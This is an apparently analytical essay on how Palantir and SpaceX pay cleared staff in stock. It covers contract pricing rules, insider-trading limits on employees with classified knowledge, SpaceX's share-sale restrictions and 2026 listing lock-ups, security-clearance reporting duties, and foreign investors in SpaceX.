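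Suppose Palantir licenses software to an agency for $10 million a year, and providing it costs $3 million a year, including staff stock valued at grant. Under a cost-reimbursement contract with an 8 percent fee, the agency would pay at most $3.24 million, and auditors could disallow the cost of any stock options. With a commercial product, the agency normally pays a fixed price and cannot demand certified data on the seller's costs. The contracting officer compares the price with what other customers pay or with competing offers. If $10 million looks fair, the agency pays it without having to consider how Palantir compensates its engineers.

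Critics could object that taxpayers pay $6.76 million more in this example. Palantir would reply that it had already spent its own money developing the software and would have lost it if nobody had bought the software. In its annual report, the company mentions an unnamed US military department that spent more than $1 billion on a custom system that was never delivered. The point about risk is fair, though Palantir has an interest in making it. The method works best when enough private customers buy the software to show what it is worth. If an agency is almost the only buyer, a "market price" may be little more than the seller's opening offer, and officials can ask for some cost information to check it.

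Palantir says enforcement of the 1994 law has brought a "significant increase" in its federal business, and it warns that repeal or a contrary court ruling would hurt its position. An AI company that sold the government the same model it sold to everyone else could probably rely on the law too. It would be much harder to argue that a model built only for a classified project was a commercial product.

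### Stock pay and revenue since 2025

Palantir recorded $684.0 million of stock-based compensation in 2025, slightly less than the $691.6 million in 2024. That averages about $154,000 for each of its 4,429 full-time employees at the end of 2025, 28 percent of whom were outside the United States. The average includes officers' awards, so a typical engineer may have received less.

The accounting figure also leaves out most of what employees gained, because it values awards at the grant date. About 26.1 million RSUs vested during 2025. They were worth $503.7 million when Palantir granted them and would have been worth $4.6 billion at the year-end share price. People who exercised options that year made another $3.0 billion on paper, though the filing does not separate executives from other staff in that total. These gains came at shareholders' expense, through dilution.

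Palantir granted no options at all from 2023 to 2025. Most of its recent awards are RSUs, which usually vest over periods of up to four years, but it has also started granting stock appreciation rights with a ceiling. The holder receives the rise in the share price above a starting level, up to a maximum. If S is the share price, X the starting price and M the maximum, the payment per share is:

min(S, M) − X, or nothing if S is below X

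A right with a starting price of $200 and a maximum of $250 pays $30 if the share reaches $230 and $50 if it reaches $400. These rights take up to nine years to vest, and holders can exercise them only during a limited window at the end, if the share price has reached a set threshold. The government would not reimburse such rights under its cost rules, but that matters little to a company that does not bill the government for its costs.

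In 2026 Palantir's newer awards looked less generous. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares had fallen by roughly 30 percent before the August results, even though revenue was growing fast. A fall of that size from the year-end price would leave a share at about $124. At that price, the RSUs granted in 2025, which had an average value of $136 at grant, would have lost about a tenth of their value. The stock appreciation rights from the same year had an average starting price of $219 and would have paid nothing. After results in November showed revenue up 96 percent on a year earlier, the shares rose briefly and then fell in a wider sell-off of AI stocks, according to *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

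Meanwhile, Palantir has become less dependent on government work. The table combines figures from its annual report, Statementdog's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026, a transcript of its August investor call), and 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026, a Chinese report on the November call).

| Period | Government revenue | Commercial revenue | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
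| 2025 | About $2.4 billion | About $2.1 billion | 54% |
| April to June 2026 | $990 million | $945 million | 51% |
| July to September 2026 | $1.145 billion | $1.168 billion | Just under 50% |

In the third quarter, Palantir's U.S. commercial revenue ($984 million) exceeded its U.S. government revenue ($953 million) for the first time. The growth in private customers supports Palantir's argument that its software is a commercial product.

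Palantir's board authorised up to $1 billion of share buybacks in 2023. The company spent $75.0 million on them in 2025 and cancelled the programme in January 2026, the same month President Trump signed his order against buybacks by underperforming defence contractors. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Either way, employees no longer need the company to buy their shares.

### The same share for cleared and uncleared staff

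Palantir's government contracts sit partly in Palantir USG, the subsidiary that sued the Army. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Congress in *Requested Materials In Addition To Written Testimony* (2024) that the parent company and this subsidiary held numerous Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. He has since also become an Army officer. Palantir's publicly traded shares are shares in the parent, so they carry a claim on all the group's earnings, whether from an intelligence agency or a hospital.

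Suppose two engineers each hold 1,000 Palantir shares. Ruth works in Virginia on a classified programme, and Tom, who has no US clearance, works in London on software for hospitals. If Ruth's programme wins a contract that adds $1 billion to the company's value, that gain is spread over about 2.39 billion shares, or about 42 cents a share. Ruth and Tom each gain about $418, though Tom may never learn why. Ruth benefits in the same way if Tom's hospital software does well.

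This makes stock easy to use in a company that does secret work. The payroll department doesn't need to know what Ruth does, and her award reveals nothing about how her programme is going. A bonus tied to the programme's results would reward her work more directly, but somebody with access would have to measure those results, and the size of the payment might reveal something about them. But with ordinary stock, Ruth's work has almost no effect on the value of her shares in a company this large, so they are mainly a reason to stay.

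Palantir warns that it could lose contracts if too many employees with security clearances left, because replacing them is slow. RSUs that vest over four years discourage Ruth from leaving for a rival halfway through a programme. A pay rise might do the same, but Palantir would have to pay it in cash.

### What investors cannot see

In the same report, Palantir says that classified programmes bring in "a portion" of its revenue. It says it can provide only limited information about these programmes, their risks or any disputes over them, so investors are less able to evaluate the business. It adds that, historically, the risks of its classified work "have not differed materially" from those of its other government contracts, a claim shareholders cannot verify.

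They have some information, because the company's published revenue totals include classified contracts. But they cannot tell how long a particular contract is likely to last or whether the customer is happy with it. Some of Palantir's own directors may not know either, if the company has excluded them from classified matters.

The law accepts some of this secrecy. An SEC regulation, Rule 0-6, forbids companies to put classified information in their filings, even where another rule would require its disclosure. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act goes further but applies to something narrower. The preceding paragraph of the Act requires listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3) removes liability under that paragraph for somebody who cooperates with a federal agency on a national security matter, if several conditions hold:

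- The head of the agency has given a specific written directive, using authority from the president.
- The directive sets out the facts that justify it.
- It expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing.

The agency must also send the intelligence committees of Congress a yearly summary of its directives. In 2006 President George W. Bush delegated the authority to issue them to the Director of National Intelligence. An investor normally cannot find out whether a company has received a directive.

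The exemption might allow a contractor to record a payment in a way that hides which agency made it, but it does not allow the contractor to lie to investors, and it has no bearing on insider trading. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence is not fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but a half-truth can be. Palantir could therefore stay silent about the loss of a classified contract, or lower its forecast without explaining why, but it could not predict strong growth in government revenue if it knew that the loss made the prediction false.

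In 2022 several shareholders sued Palantir and some of its officers and directors, accusing them of misleading the market about the company's business. One claim relied on a provision that lets investors sue insiders who traded on nonpublic information. A federal court in Colorado dismissed the combined case with prejudice in April 2025, and the shareholders appealed the following month. The dispute concerned Palantir's general prospects, so it did not settle how courts would treat classified knowledge.

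### When a cleared employee may sell

Ruth can legally own the stock. She can also legally receive it, since the vesting date was fixed long before she learned anything useful, but selling it is a problem. An employee who knows something important about the company that the public doesn't must either disclose it or refrain from trading. Disclosing classified information would be a crime, so Ruth's only legal option is not to sell.

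She has to do so only if the information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company. A top secret fact, such as the design of a sensor, can be very valuable to a foreign spy without interesting investors or affecting the share price.

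Suppose a classified contract would add $3 billion to Palantir's value if the customer renewed it, and investors who have heard only rumours put the chance of renewal at half. Palantir's market value then includes $1.5 billion for the contract. Ruth knows that the customer has decided to cancel. When the news comes out, the price should fall by about 63 cents, or a third of one percent of a $178 share, and she would save $627 by selling her 1,000 shares first. A price change that small might well not be material.

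At a start-up with 100 million shares worth $40 each, the same news would cut the share price by $15. Ruth's $40,000 holding would lose $15,000, so the information would clearly be important. Insider trading on classified knowledge is therefore a bigger risk at a small company with one or two secret customers than at one as large and varied as Palantir, whose three biggest customers together provided 16 percent of its revenue in 2025.

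Listed companies usually manage insider trading with trading windows, which let employees trade only for a few weeks after each set of quarterly results. This works well for ordinary financial news, which loses its value once the company publishes it, but poorly for classified information like Ruth's, which is still secret when the window opens and may stay so for decades.

The company can separately ban trading by people who know about a particular event, but whoever imposes the ban must know about the event too. A lawyer without the right clearance can't judge whether Ruth's information is material, and she can't explain it to him. Palantir and similar companies would need to have a cleared lawyer review trades or ban everyone in a sensitive programme from trading. A blanket ban is simpler, but an outsider who saw the list of banned employees could learn who works on the programme and when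 something is about to happen.

Pre-set trading plans offer a better solution for many employees. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, Ruth can give a broker written instructions to sell, say, 100 shares on the first trading day of each month. If she adopts the plan in good faith while she has no material nonpublic information, she has a defence against an insider trading charge, even if she learns such information later. An ordinary employee must wait 30 days before the first sale, while directors and officers must wait 90 to 120 days.

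Someone in Ruth's position should adopt the plan before she joins the programme, because afterwards she may never be free of material non-public information for long enough to start one. If the plan runs for a year and her assignment lasts for five, she may be unable to renew it. A longer plan avoids this, but she would have to predict years ahead when she will need the money. She could also arrange to sell each batch of RSUs automatically as it vests, but she would give up any later rise in the price, which was the reason many early employees joined.

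If somebody traded on classified knowledge, prosecutors would have to prove that the information was important and secret, and the agency concerned might not want to discuss it in court. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 helps in criminal cases by letting a judge approve unclassified summaries in place of secret documents. The two sides may also dispute who was cheated. In *United States v. Blaszczak*, an official at the agency that runs Medicare tipped off a consultant about planned changes in what it would pay for treatments, and hedge fund managers traded on the tips. In December 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the fraud convictions because the agency's confidential plans were not "property" under the criminal laws prosecutors had used.

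That ruling would probably not protect Ruth if she sold Palantir shares. Employees owe a duty to their own company's shareholders, so the case against her would not depend on whether a government secret counts as property. Prosecutors might have a harder time if she instead used what she learned on the programme to bet against a rival contractor.

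## SpaceX's employee share sales and 2026 listing

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, arranged employee share sales about twice a year for most of a decade, whereas Palantir bought its employees' shares only occasionally before it listed. SpaceX's engineers could work on secret launches and satellites and still sell some of their stock while the company was private. But SpaceX decided who could sell and how much, and employees had no other market for their shares until the company listed in June 2026.

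### How the regular sales worked

SpaceX gave stock to thousands of current and former workers, from rocket designers to baristas, according to *How the historic SpaceX IPO is turning everyday workers into overnight millionaires* (Revell, 2026). In 2024, when SpaceX had about 13,000 employees, TechCrunch reported that the company granted both options and RSUs. Under a stock plan the board approved in 2015, employees received nonvoting Class C shares.

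Employees needed SpaceX's permission to sell. In each round the company set a price, and employees stated how many shares they wanted to sell. SpaceX often let them sell far fewer, sometimes only a single-digit percentage of their holding. A former employee who spent most of the 2010s at SpaceX described guessing how much to request as "a whole game-theory thing" (Roytburg, 2026, *How SpaceX's most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally*).

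Roytburg attributes the cuts to heavy demand from outside investors. This is puzzling, because more buyers should have let employees sell more. The company may have limited the total on sale, or investors may have wanted newly issued shares instead. Either way, employees could count on a chance to sell but not on raising a particular sum, such as a house deposit.

### One grant from 2022 to the listing

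SpaceX's stock plan generally requires an option's exercise price to be at least a share's fair market value on the grant date, so executives' options give a rough history of the share price. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its listing, lists these options with their expiry dates. The table assumes that SpaceX granted each option ten years before it expires. All prices are adjusted for the five-for-one stock split of May 2026.

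| Date | Price per share | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| February and April 2021 | $8.40 | Executives' options |
| April 2022 | $11.20 | Executives' options |
| May 2023 | $15.40 | Executives' options |
| May 2024 | $19.40 | Executives' options |
| May 2025 | $37.00 | Executives' options |
| October 2025 | $42.40 | Executives' options |
| December 2025 | $84.20 | Sale of existing holders' shares |
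| June 2026 | $135.00 | Stock market listing |

The December figure comes from a letter in which the chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told shareholders that the next sale would be at $421 a share, or $84.20 after the split. The price had doubled in about two months.

Suppose an engineer, Lena, received options on 10,000 shares at $11.20 each in April 2022. They vest in five equal parts, one each May from 2023 to 2027. By late May 2024 she has 4,000 vested options and asks to sell half of them at $19.40 a share in an employee share sale. SpaceX lets her sell 8 percent of her vested options, or 320 shares. She pays $3,584 to exercise those options, receives $6,208 for the shares and makes $2,624 before tax.

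In December 2025 she has 5,680 vested options left, and SpaceX again lets her sell about 8 percent. She sells 450 shares at $84.20 and clears $32,850. If she had sold all 4,000 in 2024, she would have made $32,800, almost the same amount from nearly nine times as many shares. The 2024 cutbacks annoyed her but made her much richer, though the price could just as easily have fallen and left her worse off.

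Another 2,000 options vest before the listing, leaving her with 7,230 vested and 2,000 unvested. At the listing price of $135, she has a paper gain of about $895,000 on the vested options, but she has received only $35,474 in cash from the grant over four years.

SpaceX set aside up to 366 million shares for its main stock plan, including those it had issued under the plan since 2024. These shares equal about 2.8 percent of the shares outstanding after the listing and would be worth $49 billion at $135 a share. Another 75 million shares are available under a separate plan that lets employees buy stock through payroll deductions at a discount of up to 15 percent. Each employee can buy at most $25,000 worth of shares a year this way.

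Senior executives received much larger awards. Gwynne Shotwell, the president, took RSUs in place of $726,923 of her 2025 salary. That October she received options to buy 3.5 million shares at $42.40 each, a paper gain of about $328 million at the listing price. None of the options vest before September 2027, and the last vest in 2031.

Some of Johnsen's awards depend on performance. One set of options from 2022 vests as SpaceX cuts the cost of putting a ton into orbit and the cost of delivering its Starlink satellite internet service. Another 4 million options could vest if free cash flow exceeded $2 billion. In a January 2026 order on defence contractors, President Trump objected to tying executives' incentive pay to free cash flow. SpaceX amended those 4 million options in 2026.

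### Cleared engineers and fixed-price launches

About a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, roughly $3.7 billion of $18.7 billion, came from federal agencies. The total includes revenue from Musk's AI company xAI and the social network X, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026. The federal share would probably be higher without them, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions*. If none of the federal revenue came from the AI business, federal agencies would account for about 24 percent of SpaceX's remaining revenue.

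Part of this work is highly sensitive. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in a programme that the Space Force manages with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. SpaceX also operates Starshield, a secure network for national security customers that uses Starlink technology and has satellites that can carry customers' own sensors. Washington Technology lists missile warning, target tracking and reconnaissance among its uses.

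SpaceX tells investors that some of its contracts require a facility clearance and personnel clearances for certain employees. Without these clearances, it could not bid for or carry out some classified programmes, and customers could end existing contracts. It says engineers with advanced skills and, in some cases, clearances are in great demand and likely to remain scarce. Restrictions on foreign labour make the shortage worse, since many of the best engineers come from abroad.

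An engineer who already has a clearance is therefore worth more to SpaceX than an equally good one who has to wait for it. As at Palantir, stock that vests over several years gives the cleared engineer a reason to stay.

The government mostly does not reimburse SpaceX directly for that stock. The Space segment, which covers launches and spacecraft, earns most of its revenue from fixed-price contracts, so the rule that makes options like Lena's unallowable rarely matters there.

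Staff share in SpaceX's results through the value of their stock. The Space segment lost $657 million in 2025 on revenue of $4.1 billion, after SpaceX spent $3.0 billion developing Starship, its largest rocket. Investors accepted the loss because they expected Starship to pay off later. A contractor that had to show a steady profit on each government programme would have found it harder to offer staff the same potential gain.

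Despite its use of fixed prices, SpaceX still seems to have some contracts where the cost rules matter. It warns investors that government audits can lead to disputes over which costs are allowable.

### Shares the company could take back

Lena could lose her vested stock if she left SpaceX. Internal documents that TechCrunch saw in 2024 gave the company the right to buy back an employee's vested shares within six months of the employee's departure, whatever the reason. If SpaceX had fired the employee for cause, it could pay $0 a share.

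SpaceX could also bar current and former employees from the regular sales for reasons that included "an act of dishonesty against the company" and violations of written company policy. One former employee told TechCrunch that people often did not know about the dishonesty condition when they signed up to receive stock. Another said SpaceX tried to make departing employees sign a promise not to disparage it. SpaceX did not respond to TechCrunch's questions.

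Mary Russell, a lawyer specialising in stock options, told TechCrunch that it was unusual for a venture-backed start-up to claim a right to repurchase vested shares from someone who had done nothing wrong. She also thought it unusual to exclude people from a share sale for misconduct.

The effect on Lena would have depended on how she left. If she had resigned in June 2024, after selling her first 320 shares, she could have exercised her other 3,680 vested options for $41,216. If SpaceX had then bought those shares at $19.40 each, she would have received $71,392, a modest profit. The same shares were worth $496,800 at the listing two years later. If SpaceX had instead dismissed her for cause and paid nothing for the shares, she would have lost the $41,216 and any tax she had already paid on them.

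A ban from the sales was less final than losing the stock, though it could last for years. Lena would still own her shares and could wait for a listing, but SpaceX gave staff no date for one. Someone who needed money for medical bills or a divorce would have found the ban almost as bad.

SpaceX had some legitimate reasons for wanting this control. A company might reasonably refuse to reward someone who stole its designs. A cleared company also has to know who owns its shares, and a right to buy them back from departing staff helps it keep them from buyers the government would distrust. But SpaceX doesn't need to set the price at $0 to do that, and it could get much of the same protection by approving each buyer.

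After listing, SpaceX lost most of the leverage it had from banning people from its employee share sales, as Palantir did after its own listing, because Lena can sell through a broker once her lock-up ends.

It is less clear what happened to the repurchase rights. Start-ups often write agreements so that these rights end when the company lists, because they are hard to combine with public trading. But the lock-up rules in SpaceX's prospectus allow holders to transfer shares back to the company under agreements that give it an option to repurchase them. Lawyers routinely include such exceptions, so the wording does not prove that SpaceX can still take back anyone's vested shares. Employees would have to check the agreement for each grant.

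The new stock plan also lets SpaceX recover awards under any clawback policy it adopts. Listed companies must have a policy for recovering some executive pay if they correct serious errors in their accounts, but the plan's wording allows a broader one. However, SpaceX needs an employee's consent to amend an existing award in a way that impairs the employee's rights.

Unvested stock is still SpaceX's simplest leverage over employees. Lena loses her last 2,000 options if she leaves or the company dismisses her before May 2027, as she would at almost any company that pays in stock.

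### Reporting wrongdoing with shares at stake

These terms matter more for cleared staff because they can complain to fewer people. Suppose Lena discovers that a colleague has falsified test results for a classified satellite. She cannot take the details to a journalist, and she can show them to her own lawyer only if the government clears the lawyer. She can report internally, or to officials with the right clearances, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates fraud and waste. Either way, managers at SpaceX might find out or guess who reported it.

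Federal law forbids the company to punish her for this. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects employees of Pentagon and NASA contractors who report gross waste, a substantial danger to public safety, or a violation of law connected with a contract. They must report to someone the law lists, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. The employer may not dismiss them, demote them or "otherwise discriminate" against them for reporting. That last phrase should cover taking back their stock, though a court would have to decide its scope.

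The section makes an exception for intelligence agencies and for much of what contractors learn while working for them. An engineer on a spy satellite programme may therefore have to rely on a separate law, section 3234 of Title 50, which also forbids reprisals against intelligence contractors' employees. Section 3234 leaves enforcement to the president and gives the employee no clear right to sue.

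Proving a reprisal could be difficult. SpaceX could bar Lena from the next sale without mentioning her report, saying instead that she had broken a written policy by copying files or discussing the problem with a colleague. She would then have to show that her report was a cause of the decision, perhaps with evidence that she could not reveal in open court.

The six-month repurchase right could cause another problem because it applied after people had left. Courts disagree about whether the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government, protects former employees from retaliation. A federal appeals court in Denver ruled in 2018 that the act did not cover retaliation that began after employment ended, but one in Cincinnati ruled in 2021 that it could. A cautious employee might therefore wait to report the faulty satellite until she had sold her shares, when it might already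 be in orbit.

Federal purchasing rules bar contractors from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting fraud or waste to the proper officials, so a promise not to disparage the company should not stop a departing engineer from going to the inspector general. But she may not know that when she reads a threatening agreement on her last day, especially if she has $500,000 in stock that SpaceX could repurchase.

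The TechCrunch documents do not show that SpaceX ever used these powers against someone who reported wrongdoing on a government contract, but former employees told TechCrunch that the terms discouraged people from criticising the company. The listing should make staff less afraid to speak up, at least if they can now sell their shares. The simplest remedy for an AI company that is still private and wants to do classified work would be to state in its stock agreements that a protected report can never justify repurchasing someone's shares or barring them from a sale.

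### The listing and its lock-ups

As the listing approached, SpaceX moved a vesting date from May to April 2026 to reassure staff worried about how much stock they would have available to sell, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026). As it turned out, the May date would also have come before the listing.

SpaceX began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. It raised about $86 billion, a record for a listing, by selling less than 5 percent of its stock. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Share Price Surge Creates Paper Millionaires* counted more than 4,400 new millionaires inside the company after the first day, when the shares closed near $161. Most of their wealth was still on paper because they could not yet sell their shares.

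SpaceX also reserved up to 5 percent of the shares on offer, or 27.8 million shares worth $3.75 billion, for certain employees and people its executives had chosen. They paid the same $135 a share as other buyers. Buyers needed cash to invest, so the programme would have done little for a technician whose savings were already in SpaceX stock. The general lock-up did not apply to shares that ordinary employees bought in the offering, so they may have been able to sell those shares much sooner than the stock they had earned.

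For earned stock, SpaceX replaced the usual single release date with a long series of them. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk can't sell a single SpaceX share for a year*, counted 15 dates across all shareholders. Musk had to wait 366 days, and some large investors had to hold part of their stock until after the results for the second quarter of 2027. Ordinary employees followed a shorter schedule, set out in SpaceX's prospectus:

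| Release date | Share of an employee's locked stock |
|---|---|
| Two trading days after second-quarter results (6 August) | 20% |
| Five dates between 70 and 135 days after the final prospectus | 7% each, or 35% in total |
| Two trading days after third-quarter results | 28% |
| 180 days after the final prospectus (early December) | The remaining 17% |

Employees could have sold another 10 percent in August if the share price had been at least $175.50, 30 percent above the listing price, on five of the ten trading days before the results. The price was well below that by then.

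The schedule was meant to stop billions of shares from reaching the market at once, which one specialist told Gerut could be "catastrophic" for the price. It also kept employees from selling at the highest prices. The shares reached $226 within days of the listing, giving Lena a paper gain of $1.55 million on her 7,230 vested options. In early July they were at about $162. Towfighi reports in *SpaceX rises 6% after more than 900 million shares are unlocked* that they fell almost 14 percent on 5 August, the day before the first release, to $108.27, then a record low. At that price, Lena's paper gain was about $702,000.

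SpaceX's share price rose by over 6 percent on 6 August, when the first release made more than 900 million shares available. Many investors had expected a crash. Roytburg describes a single trade of about 7 million shares at the opening bell, at about $107 a share, a price the parties had agreed overnight. Analysts told her that many traders had sold in the preceding weeks because they expected the release to push the price down. Some of them then had to buy shares to close their bets.

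If Lena sold everything she could that day, she sold 1,446 shares at about $115 and made about $150,000 before tax. That was more than four times what she had made in four years from the company's earlier sales.

An engineer who knows classified facts about a coming launch or contract would face the same insider-trading problem as Palantir's cleared staff. If SpaceX allowed it, the lock-up rules let her adopt a pre-set trading plan before her shares were released from the lock-up, provided the plan scheduled no sales until then. But someone already working on a secret programme in June 2026 may have had too much inside information to adopt one.

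### Whether staff leave after a windfall

A listing is especially risky for a company doing classified work, because if hundreds of engineers become rich and resign together, their replacements may wait months for clearances. Similar resignations could happen at an AI company whose researchers have waited years to sell their shares.

The public evidence from SpaceX is more about share sales than resignations. The former employee who spoke to Roytburg said nobody was planning a mass sale in August. Staff had been able to sell shares for ten years, he said, so they were not "waiting to get their first dollar back". Former employees had formed informal groups, mainly to help one another deal with financial advisers and sudden wealth.

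This account comes from one anonymous former employee. The rise in the share price is not conclusive either, since employees may have sold heavily while demand was even stronger. But his explanation is plausible, because someone who has already paid off a mortgage through earlier sales has less reason to leave as soon as the lock-up ends. Regular sales may therefore help prevent a sudden wave of departures after a listing, although they also let people save enough to leave earlier.

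SpaceX warns investors that a tight labour market has made it harder to recruit qualified people, especially in its AI business, and that continued turnover could damage morale as it expands that business. It presents this as a general risk and does not connect it to the listing.

After a listing, people stay at the company mostly because of stock that has not vested. At $115 a share, Lena would give up about $208,000 by leaving before May 2027. After that, her reason to stay depends on newer grants. A colleague who received options in June to buy shares at $135 would have gained nothing by exercising them in August, when the shares traded for less.

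The fall in SpaceX's share price may have made its newest engineers easier for rivals to hire away than the employees who became millionaires. SpaceX can counter this by granting the newer engineers more stock at the lower price.

### What a newly rich engineer must report

Becoming rich does not disqualify anyone from holding a security clearance. The main rules are in two directives from the Director of National Intelligence, both in force since June 2017. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4) contains the guidelines officials use to decide who may hold a clearance, and SEAD 3 lists what clearance holders must report. The government's operating manual for cleared companies applies the reporting duties to contractors' staff.

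Besides debt, SEAD 4 treats "unexplained affluence" as a concern, meaning a lifestyle, a rise in net worth or money transfers that do not fit a person's known legal income. The money could come from a foreign intelligence service or from crime.

Lena can prove that her wealth came from a legal source with her grant agreement, the records of SpaceX's earlier sales and her broker's statement from August. The guidelines expressly count a legal source in a person's favour. Stock pay is easier to document than most other sudden wealth, such as cash from a relative abroad. The listing also made it widely known that SpaceX staff had become rich, so colleagues are less likely to find a new car suspicious.

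She may still have to report it under SEAD 3, depending on her clearance level. At the Secret level, the reportable financial items are bankruptcy and debts more than 120 days overdue. At the Top Secret level, people must also report "any unusual infusion of assets of $10,000 or greater", with an inheritance or gambling winnings as examples.

The directive does not specify whether stock pay counts as unusual. An engineer who receives about $3,000 from a routine company sale is below the threshold. Someone who receives $33,000 in one of her employer's twice-yearly sales could argue that it is part of her normal pay. That argument would be much harder to make for $150,000 received in one day after a record listing. If Lena has a Top Secret clearance, she would be wise to report the sale to SpaceX's facility security officer and keep the paperwork. Reporting is little trouble, and officials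 could treat a deliberate failure to report as a sign of dishonesty.

How she spends the money may raise more questions than how she earned it. With a Top Secret clearance, she would have to report:

- buying a holiday flat in Portugal;
- opening a Portuguese bank account to pay its bills;
- becoming directly involved in a foreign business, for example by joining the board of a start-up in Berlin.

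Under SEAD 4, officials can ask whether foreign interests like these could expose her to pressure or give her a conflict of interest. They consider the size and nature of the holding. A flat worth a small part of her wealth would probably cause little difficulty if she reported it. She could lose her clearance if she put most of her money into a company with ties to a hostile government. A diversified fund that trades on a US exchange and owns some foreign shares is much safer, and the standard clearance questionnaire, Form SF-86, has long excluded such funds from its questions about foreign financial interests.

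Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, provides for financial disclosure by people with access to especially sensitive information, including codes and the technical systems that collect intelligence. Engineers working on spy satellites could fall into that group and might have to list their assets and debts regularly, including those of their spouses and dependent children.

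Losing money on shares can create a bigger clearance problem than making it. Suppose Lena exercises her 1,446 unlocked options in August but keeps the shares, hoping the price will recover. With the most common kind of option, she immediately owes income tax on the $150,000 gain, which is $60,000 at a combined rate of 40 percent. If the price later fell to $40, all those shares would be worth less than the tax. SpaceX would normally withhold some of the tax when she exercised, but perhaps not all, and failure to pay taxes is a concern under SEAD 4.

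Once the lock-up ends, employees can also borrow against their shares instead of selling them, which is riskier still. If the price falls, the lender can demand repayment at short notice and sell the shares. An engineer who borrowed heavily to buy a house could go from millionaire to debtor in a few weeks, and would have to report the debt if it became more than 120 days overdue. A cleared company could reduce that risk by giving staff independent advice on tax and borrowing before the lock-up ends, and a briefing from its security officer on what they must report.

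## Foreign and controlling shareholders at SpaceX

Lena had no say in who bought her shares in SpaceX's employee sales. SpaceX controlled who could become a shareholder, even when outside investors sold to one another. It had good reason for this control, because a company with a facility clearance must account for its foreign owners. Most of what the public knows about SpaceX's foreign owners comes from a Delaware lawsuit over a stake being sold by a private equity firm rather than an employee.

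SpaceX also has an American shareholder, Elon Musk, who controls the board but reportedly is not allowed to see some of the company's most secret work. The rules on foreign ownership were not designed for an American owner in this position.

### A cancelled Chinese purchase

In 2021 Iqbaljit Kahlon, an investor close to SpaceX's leadership, had the chance to buy more than $500 million of SpaceX stock from a firm in Florida. His firm, Tomales Bay Capital, regularly bought SpaceX shares, put them into funds and charged other investors fees to join. For this purchase he raised $50 million from Leo Group, a Shanghai-based company. A Leo executive later testified that the company was told on their first call that it would be best not to disclose SpaceX's name.

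Leo disclosed its purchase in a regulatory filing, which the Chinese business press reported. SpaceX then had the purchase cancelled. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, testified that the coverage was "not helpful for our company as a government contractor" because competitors could use it against SpaceX. Kahlon testified that he had planned to tell Johnsen about Leo and expected him to approve.

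SpaceX itself bought much of the Florida firm's stake and let Kahlon buy a smaller part. A private company can often keep out an unwelcome buyer by buying the shares itself, but President Trump's January 2026 order on buybacks might prevent an underperforming contractor from doing so.

The news outlet ProPublica reported the testimony in March 2025. Kahlon said SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors but found them "acceptable" if they came through offshore vehicles, typically in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong. Johnsen said SpaceX had no formal policy on investors from hostile countries, only "preferences that kind of feel like a policy". He asked fund managers to stay away from Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean owners.

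Nobody asked Johnsen in the public part of his testimony whether an offshore vehicle made Chinese money acceptable, so the evidence for that exception comes mainly from Kahlon, a party to the lawsuit. Johnsen did say, however, that he trusted Kahlon to bring in only investors SpaceX approved of.

ProPublica consulted 13 lawyers and other specialists. Twelve had never heard of an American company with such a requirement and could think of no purpose for it except concealment. The thirteenth had heard of companies doing this to hide foreign investment. A more innocent explanation is that SpaceX wanted to keep legal investments out of the news. The court records contained no allegation that the Chinese investments broke the law.

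### The investor list

In October 2025 ProPublica reported on newly unsealed testimony in which Kahlon said some Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table", meaning they were listed as SpaceX shareholders themselves. All the Chinese investors known until then had invested indirectly, by owning part of a fund that held SpaceX shares. In the testimony, Kahlon did not identify the direct investors or say how much they owned.

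More names emerged in June 2026, after the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that Tomales Bay's investor list should be public. ProPublica found at least a dozen investors with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, who had each invested $800,000 to $40 million from 2018 to 2021. One entity, which invested $15 million, belonged to David Su, co-founder of the Beijing venture capital firm MPCi. MPCi has backed Chinese competitors of SpaceX, including two satellite companies under US sanctions. ProPublica said there was no evidence that Su had done anything improper.

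MPCi replied that Su was a Singapore citizen living in Singapore and had received no nonpublic information about SpaceX. Ryan Stonerock, a lawyer for Tomales Bay, said that "the vast majority, if not all" of the investors on the list were not citizens of any foreign adversary, and that none were agents of one. He said that some people with mailing addresses in China or Russia lived elsewhere, and that the investors were passive and had received only their fund's financial reports, including quarterly valuations. SpaceX did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

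Stonerock's point about citizenship addresses only part of the concern. The Pentagon defines a foreign interest as any foreign government, any business formed under foreign law, or any person who is not a US citizen or national (Federal Register, 2026). A Singaporean investor is a foreign interest under this definition, though officials would probably worry less about him than about a Chinese citizen. An American living in Shanghai is not a foreign interest, even though the Chinese government could pressure him.

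### How a FOCI review would treat these stakes

A FOCI review starts with disclosure on Form 328, which has a 5 percent threshold. The largest stake on the list, at $40 million, would have been only about 0.12 percent of SpaceX at its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion. But the threshold applies to each class of stock, so a $40 million holding would reach it in a class worth $800 million.

Officials then consider whether the foreign holder has any power over the company. A foreign holder is unlikely to have any at SpaceX, because Musk has about 82.4 percent of the votes, according to SpaceX. Someone who bought every share he doesn't own still couldn't elect a director.

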